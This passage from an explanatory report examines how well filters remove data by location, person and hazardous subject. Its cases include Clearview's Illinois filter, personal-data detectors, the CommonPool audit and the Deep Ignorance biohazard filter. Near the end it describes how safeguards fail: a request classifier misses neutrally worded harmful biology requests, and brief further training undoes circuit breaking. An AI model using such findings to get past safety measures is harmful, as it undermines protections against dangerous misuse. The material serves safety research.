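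share missed = 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.838

The combined recall is therefore about 16%. Of one million photographs of residents, the filter removes about 162,000 and leaves 838,000.

Assuming independence makes little difference at rates this low. If no photograph had more than one of the signals, recall would be 17%. If every photograph with a geotag or a local server also had a web address that indicated the place, recall would be 10%. To reach 90% recall, three independent checks would each have to catch about 54% of the photographs, and reading geotags more carefully won't achieve that if the platforms have deleted them.

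The filter protects even fewer people than these figures suggest, because most people appear in more than one photograph. In 2022 Clearview announced that it was on track to hold 100 billion faceprints within a year, which the ACLU worked out as 14 for every person on Earth. Take a resident with 14 photographs, and suppose the filter catches each one independently. The chance that it catches all of them is:

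| Recall per photograph | Chance that all 14 photographs are removed |
|---|---|
| 16% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 87% |

One remaining photograph can be enough for a search to find the person. A person's pictures often come from the same few websites, so the filter will tend to catch or miss them together, not independently as the table assumes. The filter is therefore more likely to remove all of a person's pictures than the table indicates. Even so, a filter with fairly high recall per photograph can leave most residents in the database.

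Leakage also grows with the database if recall stays the same. Clearview held about three billion images during the Canadian investigation in 2020 and 2021, and an Australian tribunal put the number at 30 billion in 2023. If residents made up a constant share of those images, a filter that kept missing the same fraction of residents' photographs would have let through about ten times as many by 2023.

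### Visitors, former residents and namesakes

The same signals also remove photos of people who have never lived in Illinois. The geotag check removes photos of visitors to the state, and the server check removes photos stored on servers there, wherever the subject lives. The keyword check removes photos of the London cast of the musical *Chicago*. It would miss a page about a school in Peoria unless Clearview's keyword list includes smaller towns. The filing gives only two examples of the keywords.

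These errors can make up a large part of what a filter removes. Suppose a database holds 100 million photographs, 4% of which show residents. The filter has the 16% recall from the example above, and it wrongly removes 0.5% of everyone else's photographs. (The 4% and 0.5% are also assumptions.) It removes about 648,000 photographs of residents and 480,000 of other people, so its precision is 57%. About 3.35 million photographs of residents remain.

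Few people will complain that a company left them out of a face-search database, so these false positives mainly hurt Clearview. In a training corpus, a developer who dropped every page with "Chicago" in its web address would lose a good deal of local journalism and history, and the model would probably know less about the city. It would still learn about Chicago residents from pages without the word in their addresses.

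### Clearview's two accounts of the same filter

In the United States, Clearview argued that the filter fully resolved the lawsuits. It told the federal court that an injunction was unnecessary because it had "addressed each and every one of plaintiff's requested areas of relief", according to MediaPost's *Clearview Won't Use Facial Recognition Technology On Photos Connected To Illinois*. That October it asked an Illinois state court to dismiss the ACLU's case as moot. The company argued that its changes had stopped the collection of Illinois residents' biometric data before the ACLU sued, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI seeks dismissal of biometric data privacy suit*. In August 2021, the judge refused to dismiss the case.

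In Canada, Clearview emphasised the filter's defects. The federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec jointly investigated the company, and in February 2021 they recommended that it stop collecting images and facial data from individuals in Canada and delete what it had. Before they published their report, Clearview had offered to limit, on a best-efforts basis, the images it could identify as Canadian. In May 2021 it wrote that the recommendations were impossible to carry out because it could not tell from a photograph whether the person had been in Canada at the time, or was a Canadian citizen or resident.

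The Alberta and British Columbia commissioners asked why Clearview could not do for their provinces what it had done for Illinois. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Order P2021-12* (2021), Clearview replied that its Illinois signals were "a very imperfect proxy" for identifying people from the state. Metadata, where it existed, would show where someone took a photograph, not where the people in it lived.

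Clearview was right about the technical point. Its claims that it could filter geotagged photographs but could not identify residents were also partly consistent. But its two accounts conflict over what the filter had achieved. Clearview had told the state court that the filter stopped the collection of Illinois residents' data, which cannot be true if the signals were a very imperfect proxy for residence.

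### Imperfect filters as a legal remedy

The Alberta commissioner, Jill Clayton, accepted that the filter was imperfect but saw nothing to prevent a regulator from directing a company to use a very imperfect proxy. In December 2021, Clayton ordered Clearview to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial data from individuals in Alberta and to delete what it held. To comply, Clearview had to take good-faith steps similar to those in Illinois and report on them within 50 days. Those steps would fall far short of the 100% recall that the prohibition requires if read literally.

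In British Columbia, Commissioner Michael McEvoy issued a similar order a week later but rejected Clearview's account of the difficulty. He concluded that the company could "severely limit if not eliminate" its collection of British Columbians' data, and that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". The order requires best efforts, and he expected at least the same safeguards as in Illinois. His conclusion seems too optimistic about the technology. He relied on Clearview's arguments in the Illinois litigation, not on a measurement of the filter, and a filter like the one in the worked example would fail to remove five photographs in six. Clayton's reasoning is sounder because it doesn't depend on the filter working well.

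Clearview challenged both orders in court and has lost at every stage decided so far. In 2025 Alberta's Court of King's Bench found the order clear and enforceable and held that Clearview had caused its own inability to isolate Albertans' data, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The court struck out part of Alberta's definition of "publicly available" information as unconstitutional, because it excluded nearly everything on the internet, but upheld the order because Clearview's purpose was unreasonable.

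In British Columbia, Clearview argued that "best efforts" was too vague to enforce. It also objected that the commissioner had neither ordered the Illinois measures nor confirmed that they would be enough, and that the order covered "individuals" in the province rather than "residents". The last objection concerns a real gap in the definition of the category. "Individuals" in British Columbia includes a tourist from Seattle who is there for a weekend but excludes a Vancouver resident on holiday in Seattle. A geotag filter fits "individuals" better than "residents", and no filter can be tested until someone chooses between the two.

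The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in February 2026. It held that regulators routinely make best-efforts orders in privacy cases because such orders can fit an organisation's particular circumstances. Clearview had never explained why it could not copy the Illinois measures, so the commissioner could reasonably require it to show what it was able to do. The ruling puts the burden of demonstrating feasibility on the company and leaves the acceptable error rate to later negotiation.

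Both disputes were still unresolved in the most recent court records. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling, and the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. The Alberta Court of Appeal was due to hear the other case on 9 October 2026, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews*. Clearview has also challenged a similar order in Quebec. DWW, a Canadian law firm, reviewed the cases in 2026 and found no ruling on the merits there.

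The British case is mainly about whether British data law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner served an enforcement notice on the company in 2022 and fined it more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no power to do so, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes a three-day hearing that began on 19 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, or does work related to its clients' monitoring of them, and whether that work falls outside the law because it serves foreign governments.

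In the British case, Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is plausible if the company cannot tell British faces from others, because it would then have to delete everything to be sure of full compliance. The Canadian orders avoid that outcome by allowing a partial filter, which leaves many people's data in place.

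In July 2026 a US federal appeals court threw out a separate class-action settlement between Clearview and people whose photographs it had collected (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had signalled agreement to its comparatively "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The ruling did not address how well the Illinois filter worked.

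### Face search and model training

The Clearview cases apply only partly to training corpora. A face-search database keeps a separate entry for every picture, so its operator can hide an entry from search results and delete it later. If a better location signal becomes available, the operator can use it to filter the whole collection again. Clearview did something similar in 2020, when it blocked Illinois photographs it had already stored.

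A generative model, which produces new text or images, has no such entries. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers in response to all the data, so the developer cannot afterwards find a single photograph in those numbers and remove it. A filter by place therefore has to work before training. If a regulator later rejects the filter, the developer can clean the corpus, but the existing model has already learned from the uncleaned version, so the surest remedy is to train a new model on the cleaned corpus.

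Clearview also has face matching, which most developers of generative models do not have ready. When an Illinois resident fills in its opt-out form, face matching can find their pictures even if the pictures have no geotag, are not hosted on a local server and have no address that indicates the location, because the resident tells Clearview where they live. The settlement set aside just $50,000 for advertisements to tell Illinois residents about the form.

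In one respect, a missed photograph matters more in face search than in training a generative model, where one image among billions may have little effect. A face search can return that photograph, with a link to its source, to any client who uploads a picture of the same person.

### Excluding accounts by region

A social network that trains a model on its own users' posts has better evidence of where those people live than a company that scrapes the web. The network may know a user's declared country, phone country code and login locations over several years, while the scraping company collects only the public page. The network can therefore exclude every account from one country with far fewer errors about where users live, though some will have moved without updating their profiles or will connect through a service that hides their location.

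Clearview's conduct illustrates how accounts make it easier to filter people by place. In 2020 it cancelled the accounts of all its customers based in Illinois, and that summer it stopped serving Canadian clients. It knew who its customers were, but it had no accounts for the people in its photographs, and it maintained throughout that it could not sort them by country.

Account region still describes who posted something, not who it is about. A filter that excludes Irish accounts keeps pictures of Irish wedding guests in Dublin if a user in Boston uploads them. It also removes an Irish user's holiday pictures of people in Boston. Even with perfect account labels, recall cannot exceed the share of material about a country's residents that comes from accounts in that country. If that share were 80%, the filter would miss at least a fifth of the material.

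Filtering by an account's country is fairly well suited to keeping a platform from training on its own users' posts without their agreement, and most of the remaining errors come from wrong country labels. It doesn't reliably keep a country's residents out of the model, because people abroad may have written about or photographed them. It also has no effect on copies that other companies have already scraped, which no longer carry the account's country.

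## Filtering out people, faces and personal details

To exclude people from material that others post about them, a filter has to examine the text or the picture itself. "Removing personal data" can mean three tasks of very different difficulty:

- removing a type of detail, such as phone numbers or passport scans, no matter whose it is;
- removing a class of people, such as children;
- removing one named person who objects.

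A filter can recognize phone numbers by their format without knowing anything about their owners. Removing data about children requires estimating people's ages, and removing data about one person requires distinguishing them from everyone with the same name or a similar face.

In text, developers often mask personal details and keep the rest of the document. Recall then means the share of those details that the filter finds. Even if a filter masks nine of the ten details in a document, the remaining one can still identify somebody.

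### Patterns for strings with a fixed form

The simplest method is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a type of string. For an email address, it might require some letters or digits, an @ sign and a domain name. A program scans the corpus and replaces every match. The team behind SantaCoder, an early open model for writing code, replaced each email address with five random characters followed by "@example.com" (*SantaCoder*, 2023). IP addresses were harder because four numbers separated by dots can also be a software version, so the team ignored strings of four single digits unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters.

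Programs can also check whether some numbers are valid. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so a program can reject most random runs of digits.

Names have no fixed form, so filters that match patterns often miss them. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared several designs on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. The pattern-based design, which was also given the name of each document's subject, caught 800 of them, including every email address, phone number and date of birth. It missed all 100 names of the subjects' references, which it was not given. The designs that used a language-processing model caught all 900, but every document contained the same nine kinds of detail, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform on messier text. In *Hardening x402* (2026), a test on payment records, patterns were nearly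 perfect on email addresses, bank accounts, card numbers and social security numbers, but caught no names. A name-tagging model raised the share of names caught to only 55%, largely because many of them were inside web addresses, with no surrounding sentence.

A fixed format makes personal details easier to filter only if the data follows it. In *PIIBench* (2026), which pools several test collections, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, although it has a rule for detecting them.

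### Models that tag names

To find names, developers train a model on text in which people have marked the names. The model gives each token a score for several labels, such as "start of a name", "inside a name" and "not a personal detail". A decoding step then picks the most probable sequence of labels that makes sense, and the filter masks the words labeled as personal details. Adjusting the score for "not a personal detail" has the same effect as moving a classifier's threshold.

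The labels used to train detectors of personal details can contain errors. According to *StarCoder* (2023), 1,399 paid workers marked personal details in 12,000 files for the code model StarCoder. The team checked 300 files and found that the workers had caught 99% of email addresses, 89% of names, 74% of usernames and 53% of identification numbers. The team dropped identification numbers from the detector's training. The detector was also poor at telling private names from names that programmers had put in licence notices on purpose. The successor model's developers reused the detector unchanged, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). They removed names from code and discussions but only email addresses from scientific preprints.

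Newer detectors are more accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on the type of detail and the words around it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that marks eight types of personal detail. For its model card, OpenAI (2026) generated about 1,200 short English examples with a clue before the detail ("This is my home landline number") and about 1,200 with the detail alone.

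| Type of detail | Recall, detail alone | Recall, clue first | Precision, clue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Private web address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Password or key | 36.1% | 70.8% | 98.7% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Street address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 98.9% |

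The @ sign identifies an email address, but without other clues a phone number is just a run of digits. The model detects names better than phone numbers here, which seems to contradict the pattern tests, but the sentences were simple, and OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) compared five models and reported weaker results for names. The models' F1 scores were 97 to 100% on email addresses, 28 to 85% on names and below 7% on street addresses, which a model has to assemble from several pieces.

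Names are hard to filter because no complete list of them exists and many are also ordinary words. A detector has to mask "Will" when it is a person's name and leave it when it is a verb. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) give this example in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. It comes from California, where prosecutors must first read police reports with names and mentions of race removed. The researchers ran several tools on 1,067 real police narratives and estimated how many still contained at least one name.

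| Tool | Narratives with a name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, which Walia and colleagues built for this task | 2.1% |

Walia and colleagues improved bc2 after studying its mistakes on the same narratives, so its figure may be a little optimistic. Privacy Filter's result can be compatible with the 98% recall that OpenAI reports on a large synthetic benchmark, although the two look very different. If a narrative mentions names 50 times and a detector has an independent 98% chance of catching each mention, its chance of catching all of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so about 64% of such narratives would still contain a name.

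bc2 relies on a large language model, which is too slow for most training corpora. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, measured a small tagger at 2,744 words a second on one graphics card and estimated 2 to 15 words a second for language models that fit on a single card. At those speeds, four trillion words would take the tagger about 17 days on 1,000 cards, and the fastest of the language models more than eight years.

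### Other languages and other kinds of document

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists published recall figures of 86% to 99.6% for tools that remove personal details, many of them for medical records. Recall is often much lower on text unlike a tool's training examples. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) tested six open-source detectors on two collections of clinical notes, which differed from the kinds of text they were trained on. Their overall recall was between 18% and 51%, and their recall on names was between 40% and 82%. TIDE's own detector had 88% recall on one collection and 77% on the other, where its precision was only two points lower.

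Recall also varies by language. In OpenAI's clue-first test, it was 96% in English, 79% in Mandarin Chinese, 76% in Portuguese and 72% in Turkish. Detectors have fewer labelled examples to learn from in many languages, and several scripts have no capital letters to signal a name. Naming customs differ too. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a synthetic benchmark in 25 languages, reports difficulty even in labelling the parts of names with patronymics or compound surnames.

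Graehl's tagger reached an F1 of 88% on human-labelled text in seven languages, compared with 61% for Presidio. An earlier version also scored well on text like its training data, but its score dropped sharply on European Court of Human Rights judgments.

Filters also miss some personal details because they are shortened. Presidio detected 23% of the complete details in *REDACT* but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 84% of the partial ones.

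Some apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as a personal detail. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) tested five detectors on legal and medical questions and found recall of 31 to 72% and precision of 25 to 52%. OpenAI points out that this benchmark marks only details about the person asking the question, so a detector that finds a doctor's name gets a false positive. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of the benchmark's training data, the filter's F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.96.

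A developer can often close much of the gap by labelling local examples. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation of the detector of the same name, found that a smaller model outperformed the detector after training on roughly 100 to 1,000 examples, depending on the kind of text. For languages with little labelled text, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues combined pattern matching with a language model in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025). Across 13 locales, the combination scored 17% higher than language models alone. But web corpora mix hundreds of document types and languages, so a few hundred examples from one source will not be enough.

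### The CommonPool audit

The best evidence of what filters miss in practice comes from DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers took links from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and released them in a table with the captions, along with a program that downloads the images. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its subsets about 2.2 million times.

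Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million samples). They downloaded it in April 2025, when 21.4% of the image links no longer worked. They used software to extract text from the images, then used Presidio and keyword searches to flag likely personal details in that text and in the captions. The researchers inspected flagged samples by eye because Presidio often misidentified random strings as identification numbers.

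The inspection found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. In one case, a social media account in a person's name had posted a military document containing that person's social security number. CommonPool's copy came from an image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

For résumés, the researchers produced an estimate:

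1. A keyword search found 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 still had a working image.
2. After discarding illegible, fake and irrelevant images, 805 résumés and cover letters remained.
3. For 168 of these, the researchers found a public profile or news report that matched the document on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year.

Scaling up this count gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, since the search would miss résumés without the English keywords and those of people with no public profile. Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details, and some also listed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

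#### Faces that the blurring missed

CommonPool's makers tried to hide faces using a detection algorithm called SCRFD, which drew a box around each face it found. The download program blurs the area inside each box. In the makers' own comparison, SCRFD had a precision of 76% and a recall of 91%, against 86% and 94% for Amazon's commercial service, Rekognition. Models trained on the blurred images did about as well on the makers' tests as models trained on unblurred ones.

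Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random samples to look for faces that SCRFD had missed. It flagged 1,445 images in which SCRFD had found no face. The researchers looked at all of them and confirmed human faces in 854, while 357 showed drawings and 234 were false alarms. SCRFD had therefore missed faces in 0.85% of the sampled images, which across the full dataset comes to between 100 and 119 million images with an unblurred face.

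This is a minimum because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and group pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. Most of the missed faces, however, covered less than 400 pixels (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise from the image alone. For 52 of the 854, the caption or image also included a name, so identifying the person depends less on how clear the face is.

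Anyone who downloads CommonPool can switch the blurring off, and the published face bounding boxes make it easier to extract the faces. Blurring also does not change a photograph's metadata. In a sample of images with location tags, 29% had precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name.

### Photographs of children

Few images come with the subject's age, so a filter for images of children has to use other information. Hong and colleagues tried website categories. Sites that the internet company Cloudflare lists as safe for children supplied about 13,000 samples, mostly of toys and cartoons. A third of the samples came from the image host of a forum for radio-controlled models. Pictures of children were more likely to be on family blogs and news sites, which no such list covers.

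Estimating age from a face requires detecting the face first. Of the 854 images with faces that SCRFD missed, 48 clearly showed a child under 13, which corresponds to roughly six million images in the full dataset. Rekognition also estimated the missed faces to be younger on average than the detected ones, though its age estimates are unreliable.

LAION-5B, an older dataset of the same kind with about five billion images, has received more public attention because developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that the dataset contained links to identifiable photographs of Brazilian children, some with the child's name in the caption or web address. It had found at least 170, which it called a likely "significant undercount" (Fortune, 2024). A month later it reported 190 photographs of Australian children, after reviewing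 less than 0.0001% of the dataset (Scripps News). According to the Australian report, one caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool in Perth. These counts set a minimum, but they cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset unless the reviewers chose their entries at random.

The dataset's maker, LAION, had already withdrawn it in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material. It released a version without the detected links in August 2024. LAION also removed the children's photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported. In September, Human Rights Watch said that 720 Australian and Brazilian children were better protected, but warned that many others probably remained in the dataset and that models trained on the earlier version could not unlearn the pictures. Hong and colleagues recount an earlier case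 in which a person found their medical records in LAION-5B, and one of the dataset's makers replied that the hosting website was responsible.

### Removing one person

A filter for one person starts from a list of their names and, if available, a photograph. For text, a program standardizes the text, for example by ignoring accents and capitals, and searches for each spelling on the list. It then has to check whether each match refers to the right person.

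Shared names make that decision difficult. Suppose that 200 pages name the person who objected and 5,000 pages name other people with the same name (both figures are invented). Removing every match gives 100% recall on those pages but under 4% precision. The filter could also require the person's town or employer to appear on the page. If 60% of the right pages and 1% of the wrong ones meet that condition, precision rises to 71%, but 80 of the 200 pages stay in the corpus. Accepting misspellings with one wrong letter has the opposite effect, because it finds more of the person's pages and many more of other people's.

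A page can also identify someone without naming them, as "the only dentist in the village" does. Graehl's tagger has an optional label for such expressions, but the published scores do not count them. Walia and colleagues used the police reports to test how well a statistical model could rank cases within a county by whether the arrested person was non-White. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.82 with all the information and still scored 0.70 after the removals that California requires, which include names and explicit mentions of race. Guessing race is much easier than identifying an individual, but the same sort of clue, such as a neighbourhood, a workplace or a way of speaking, can make both possible.

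Matching faces, as Clearview does for its opt-out form, avoids confusing people who share a name and also finds pictures with no caption. Blurring all faces is technically simpler than finding one person's face, and it protects people who never learn that they are in the dataset.

### Objecting to Meta's AI training

On 27 May 2025, Meta began training its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Users had until the day before to object, according to heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data*. According to Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's information site, the training would cover existing and new posts, and Meta would tell adult users how to object.

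For a user's own posts, this is about as easy as filtering gets, because the user objects while logged in.

The objection does not cover posts by other people. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2025) explains that if a friend posts a photograph of someone who objected, or writes about them, Meta's use of the post depends on whether the friend has objected too. The authority suggests asking the friend to object or to delete the post. Meta also trains on public web pages and on data licensed from other companies. Anyone, with or without an account, can object to that through a separate form, but it asks for more detailed information and supporting documents. People without an account therefore have to do more work, and the filter is probably less reliable for them because Meta must find them by name or description.

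Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in Europe, lists other protections in its *DPC statement on Meta AI*, including removing identifying details, filtering datasets and filtering the model's output. These could cover some of what an objection misses, since they don't depend on knowing who objected. The commission also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work.

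### Whether a missed detail matters

Many of these misses arguably do no harm, because a model may never reproduce a phone number that appears only once among trillions of training tokens. This is probably true of details found on a single obscure page.

Filters are less likely to remove every copy of a personal detail when it appears on many sites. A filter with 95% recall misses a phone number on a single page one time in twenty, but it leaves an average of five copies of a number that appears on 100 pages. If the pages are identical, the filter will tend to catch all the copies or miss all of them. Models are also more likely to memorise text that they see repeatedly, so the details most likely to get past the filter are the ones a model is most likely to repeat. In the CommonPool audit, 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Removing duplicates before training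 helps, but it will not catch the same phone number on pages that otherwise differ.

A developer also can't tell whether personal details were filtered out by checking whether the finished model reveals any. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied email addresses in language models' training data. Some addresses that the researchers could not extract from a model became extractable after it trained further on similar text. When the researchers removed certain addresses and retrained the model, they could extract others that had seemed safe.

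A public dataset can expose people's personal details even if no one trains a model on it. Anyone who downloads CommonPool can search its captions and open the links, including those to passports and résumés.

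## Filtering hazardous subjects with keyword lists and classifiers

Developers filter out hazardous material, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, by searching for keywords associated with the subject or using a model to classify the content. Publishers don't label such pages, and the pages have no fixed format. A filter therefore can't detect them by matching a pattern, as it can an email address, because the danger depends on what the page explains.

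### Four methods and their costs

| Method | How it decides | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Searches for listed terms | Very low | Removes harmless pages that use the terms, and misses pages that use other words |
| Small trained classifier | Gives a score based on labelled examples | A few per cent of the cost of training, or less | Misjudges kinds of text that its examples did not include |
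| Prompted language model | Applies a written definition | Can exceed the cost of training | Reads the definition differently from its author |
| Two-stage pipeline | A cheap method flags documents and a better one reviews them | Slightly above the cheap method | Keeps every target that either stage misses |

A keyword search runs on ordinary processors, but it matches words regardless of context. O'Brien and colleagues give the example "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens", which shares a keyword with instructions for creating a pathogen.

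A trained classifier can tell these apart if its training examples covered both kinds of text. The fastest classifiers use only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, while slower ones are small language models that process the whole passage. Even a good classifier can depend on obvious vocabulary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier with 340 million parameters that screens users' requests, not training data, for biological hazards. It blocked 624 of 631 harmful requests. The seven it missed contained no explicit threat words and resembled ordinary protein design. A training-data filter would probably also miss some hazardous methods described in neutral terms.

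A developer can filter documents with a large language model without collecting training examples, by writing down what counts as harmful and asking the model to judge each document. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 7.7 × 10²² operations to read a corpus of 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used less than half that many to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a corpus of the same size.

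A two-stage pipeline reduces the cost by sending only flagged documents to the better method. The second stage can restore harmless documents, but it cannot find targets that the first stage missed:

pipeline recall = first-stage recall × share of flagged targets that the second stage also flags

If the first stage flags 98% of the targets and the second confirms 80% of those, the pipeline's recall is 78%. A developer can also run two methods in parallel and remove whatever either one flags, which raises recall but also removes more harmless text.

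### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The fullest public account of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The study used materials from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, whose questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP also comes with 24,453 papers on the subjects of its biology questions and 66,360 papers on general biology.

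The team built its keyword list in three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the target papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general text.
2. The same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself.
3. The team kept a term only if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the two sets of papers.

The resulting list of 6,178 terms, described earlier, included some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Two terms were enough to flag a document, so the list flagged about 34.5 million documents, or 8.42% of the pretraining corpus.

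The second stage was ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The team chose a very low threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the data for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. They did not derive it from a measured error rate. A variant with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

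Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that was used to generate synthetic examples for the classifier. If ModernBERT had read every document, filtering would have taken roughly 3% as much computation as training, assuming that flagged documents are of average length.

Even with the second stage, the filter removed a good deal of harmless text. A small random sample of the text it removed from the annealing data included an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues say their false-positive rates are probably high.

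### What the 98% recall figure covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on two sets of labelled documents. The 98% recall and 44% precision given earlier come from the larger set.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The second row is not evidence that the list also works on web pages, because the team took the added pages from those the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any. Of the 7,664 added pages, 1,027 were targets and 6,637 were harmless. Counting every one as flagged reproduces the published changes in recall and precision almost exactly.

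The recall figure therefore rests on the other 9,782 targets, which were 2,444 scientific papers and 7,338 versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. None of these papers supplied keywords, but they came from the same collection as the ones that did and covered the same subjects. The 98% is good evidence that the list catches specialist papers, and rewritten papers that keep their technical terms. It gives little idea of how often the list would miss a forum thread or popular article, which may use everyday words or only one listed term.

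Precision on web pages is easier to estimate. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it classified 11% as targets. If those pages were typical and the labels were right, the 34.5 million flagged documents included about 3.9 million targets and more than 30 million harmless documents. Nobody has measured recall on the web. Under the same assumptions, the filter would have missed about 80,000 targets if recall was 98%, 440,000 if it was 90%, and 1.7 million if it was 70%.

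O'Brien and colleagues argue that the filter's recall must have been high enough, since models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on some WMDP questions. That is reasonable for the subjects WMDP covers. But some WMDP questions are based on the same collection of papers that supplied the keywords, so the filter fits this test unusually well. Hazardous material on other subjects could have stayed in the corpus without raising the models' scores.

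### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, so that the main difference between them was the filter. They first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models also answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The team dropped those 405 and used the remaining 868 as an ordinary multiple-choice test. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

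| Filter in pretraining, then in annealing | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords, then keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages, then two stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. General biology knowledge and tricks for spotting likely answers may each explain part of that gap. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit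 patterns in the questions.

Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability. Most of the gain in the last two rows' averages came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. LAMBADA scores are volatile, and they also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team gave models a little extra training on exam questions. The higher averages therefore don't show that filtering improved the models.

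The developers also replaced the text they removed. For the model that was filtered with the keyword list in pretraining and with the list and then the classifier in annealing, the annealing replacements were documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved. Many of these were presumably ordinary biology. A developer who deleted the flagged text without replacing it might lose more.

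### Further training and facts in the prompt

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further on the subject that was filtered out. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtering as a justification for releasing model weights, so it matters how easily further training undoes the effect of filtering.

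After O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the WMDP target papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), the models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. A little training on the target papers undid it, and so did training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Training on Wikipedia did not raise the filtered models' scores.

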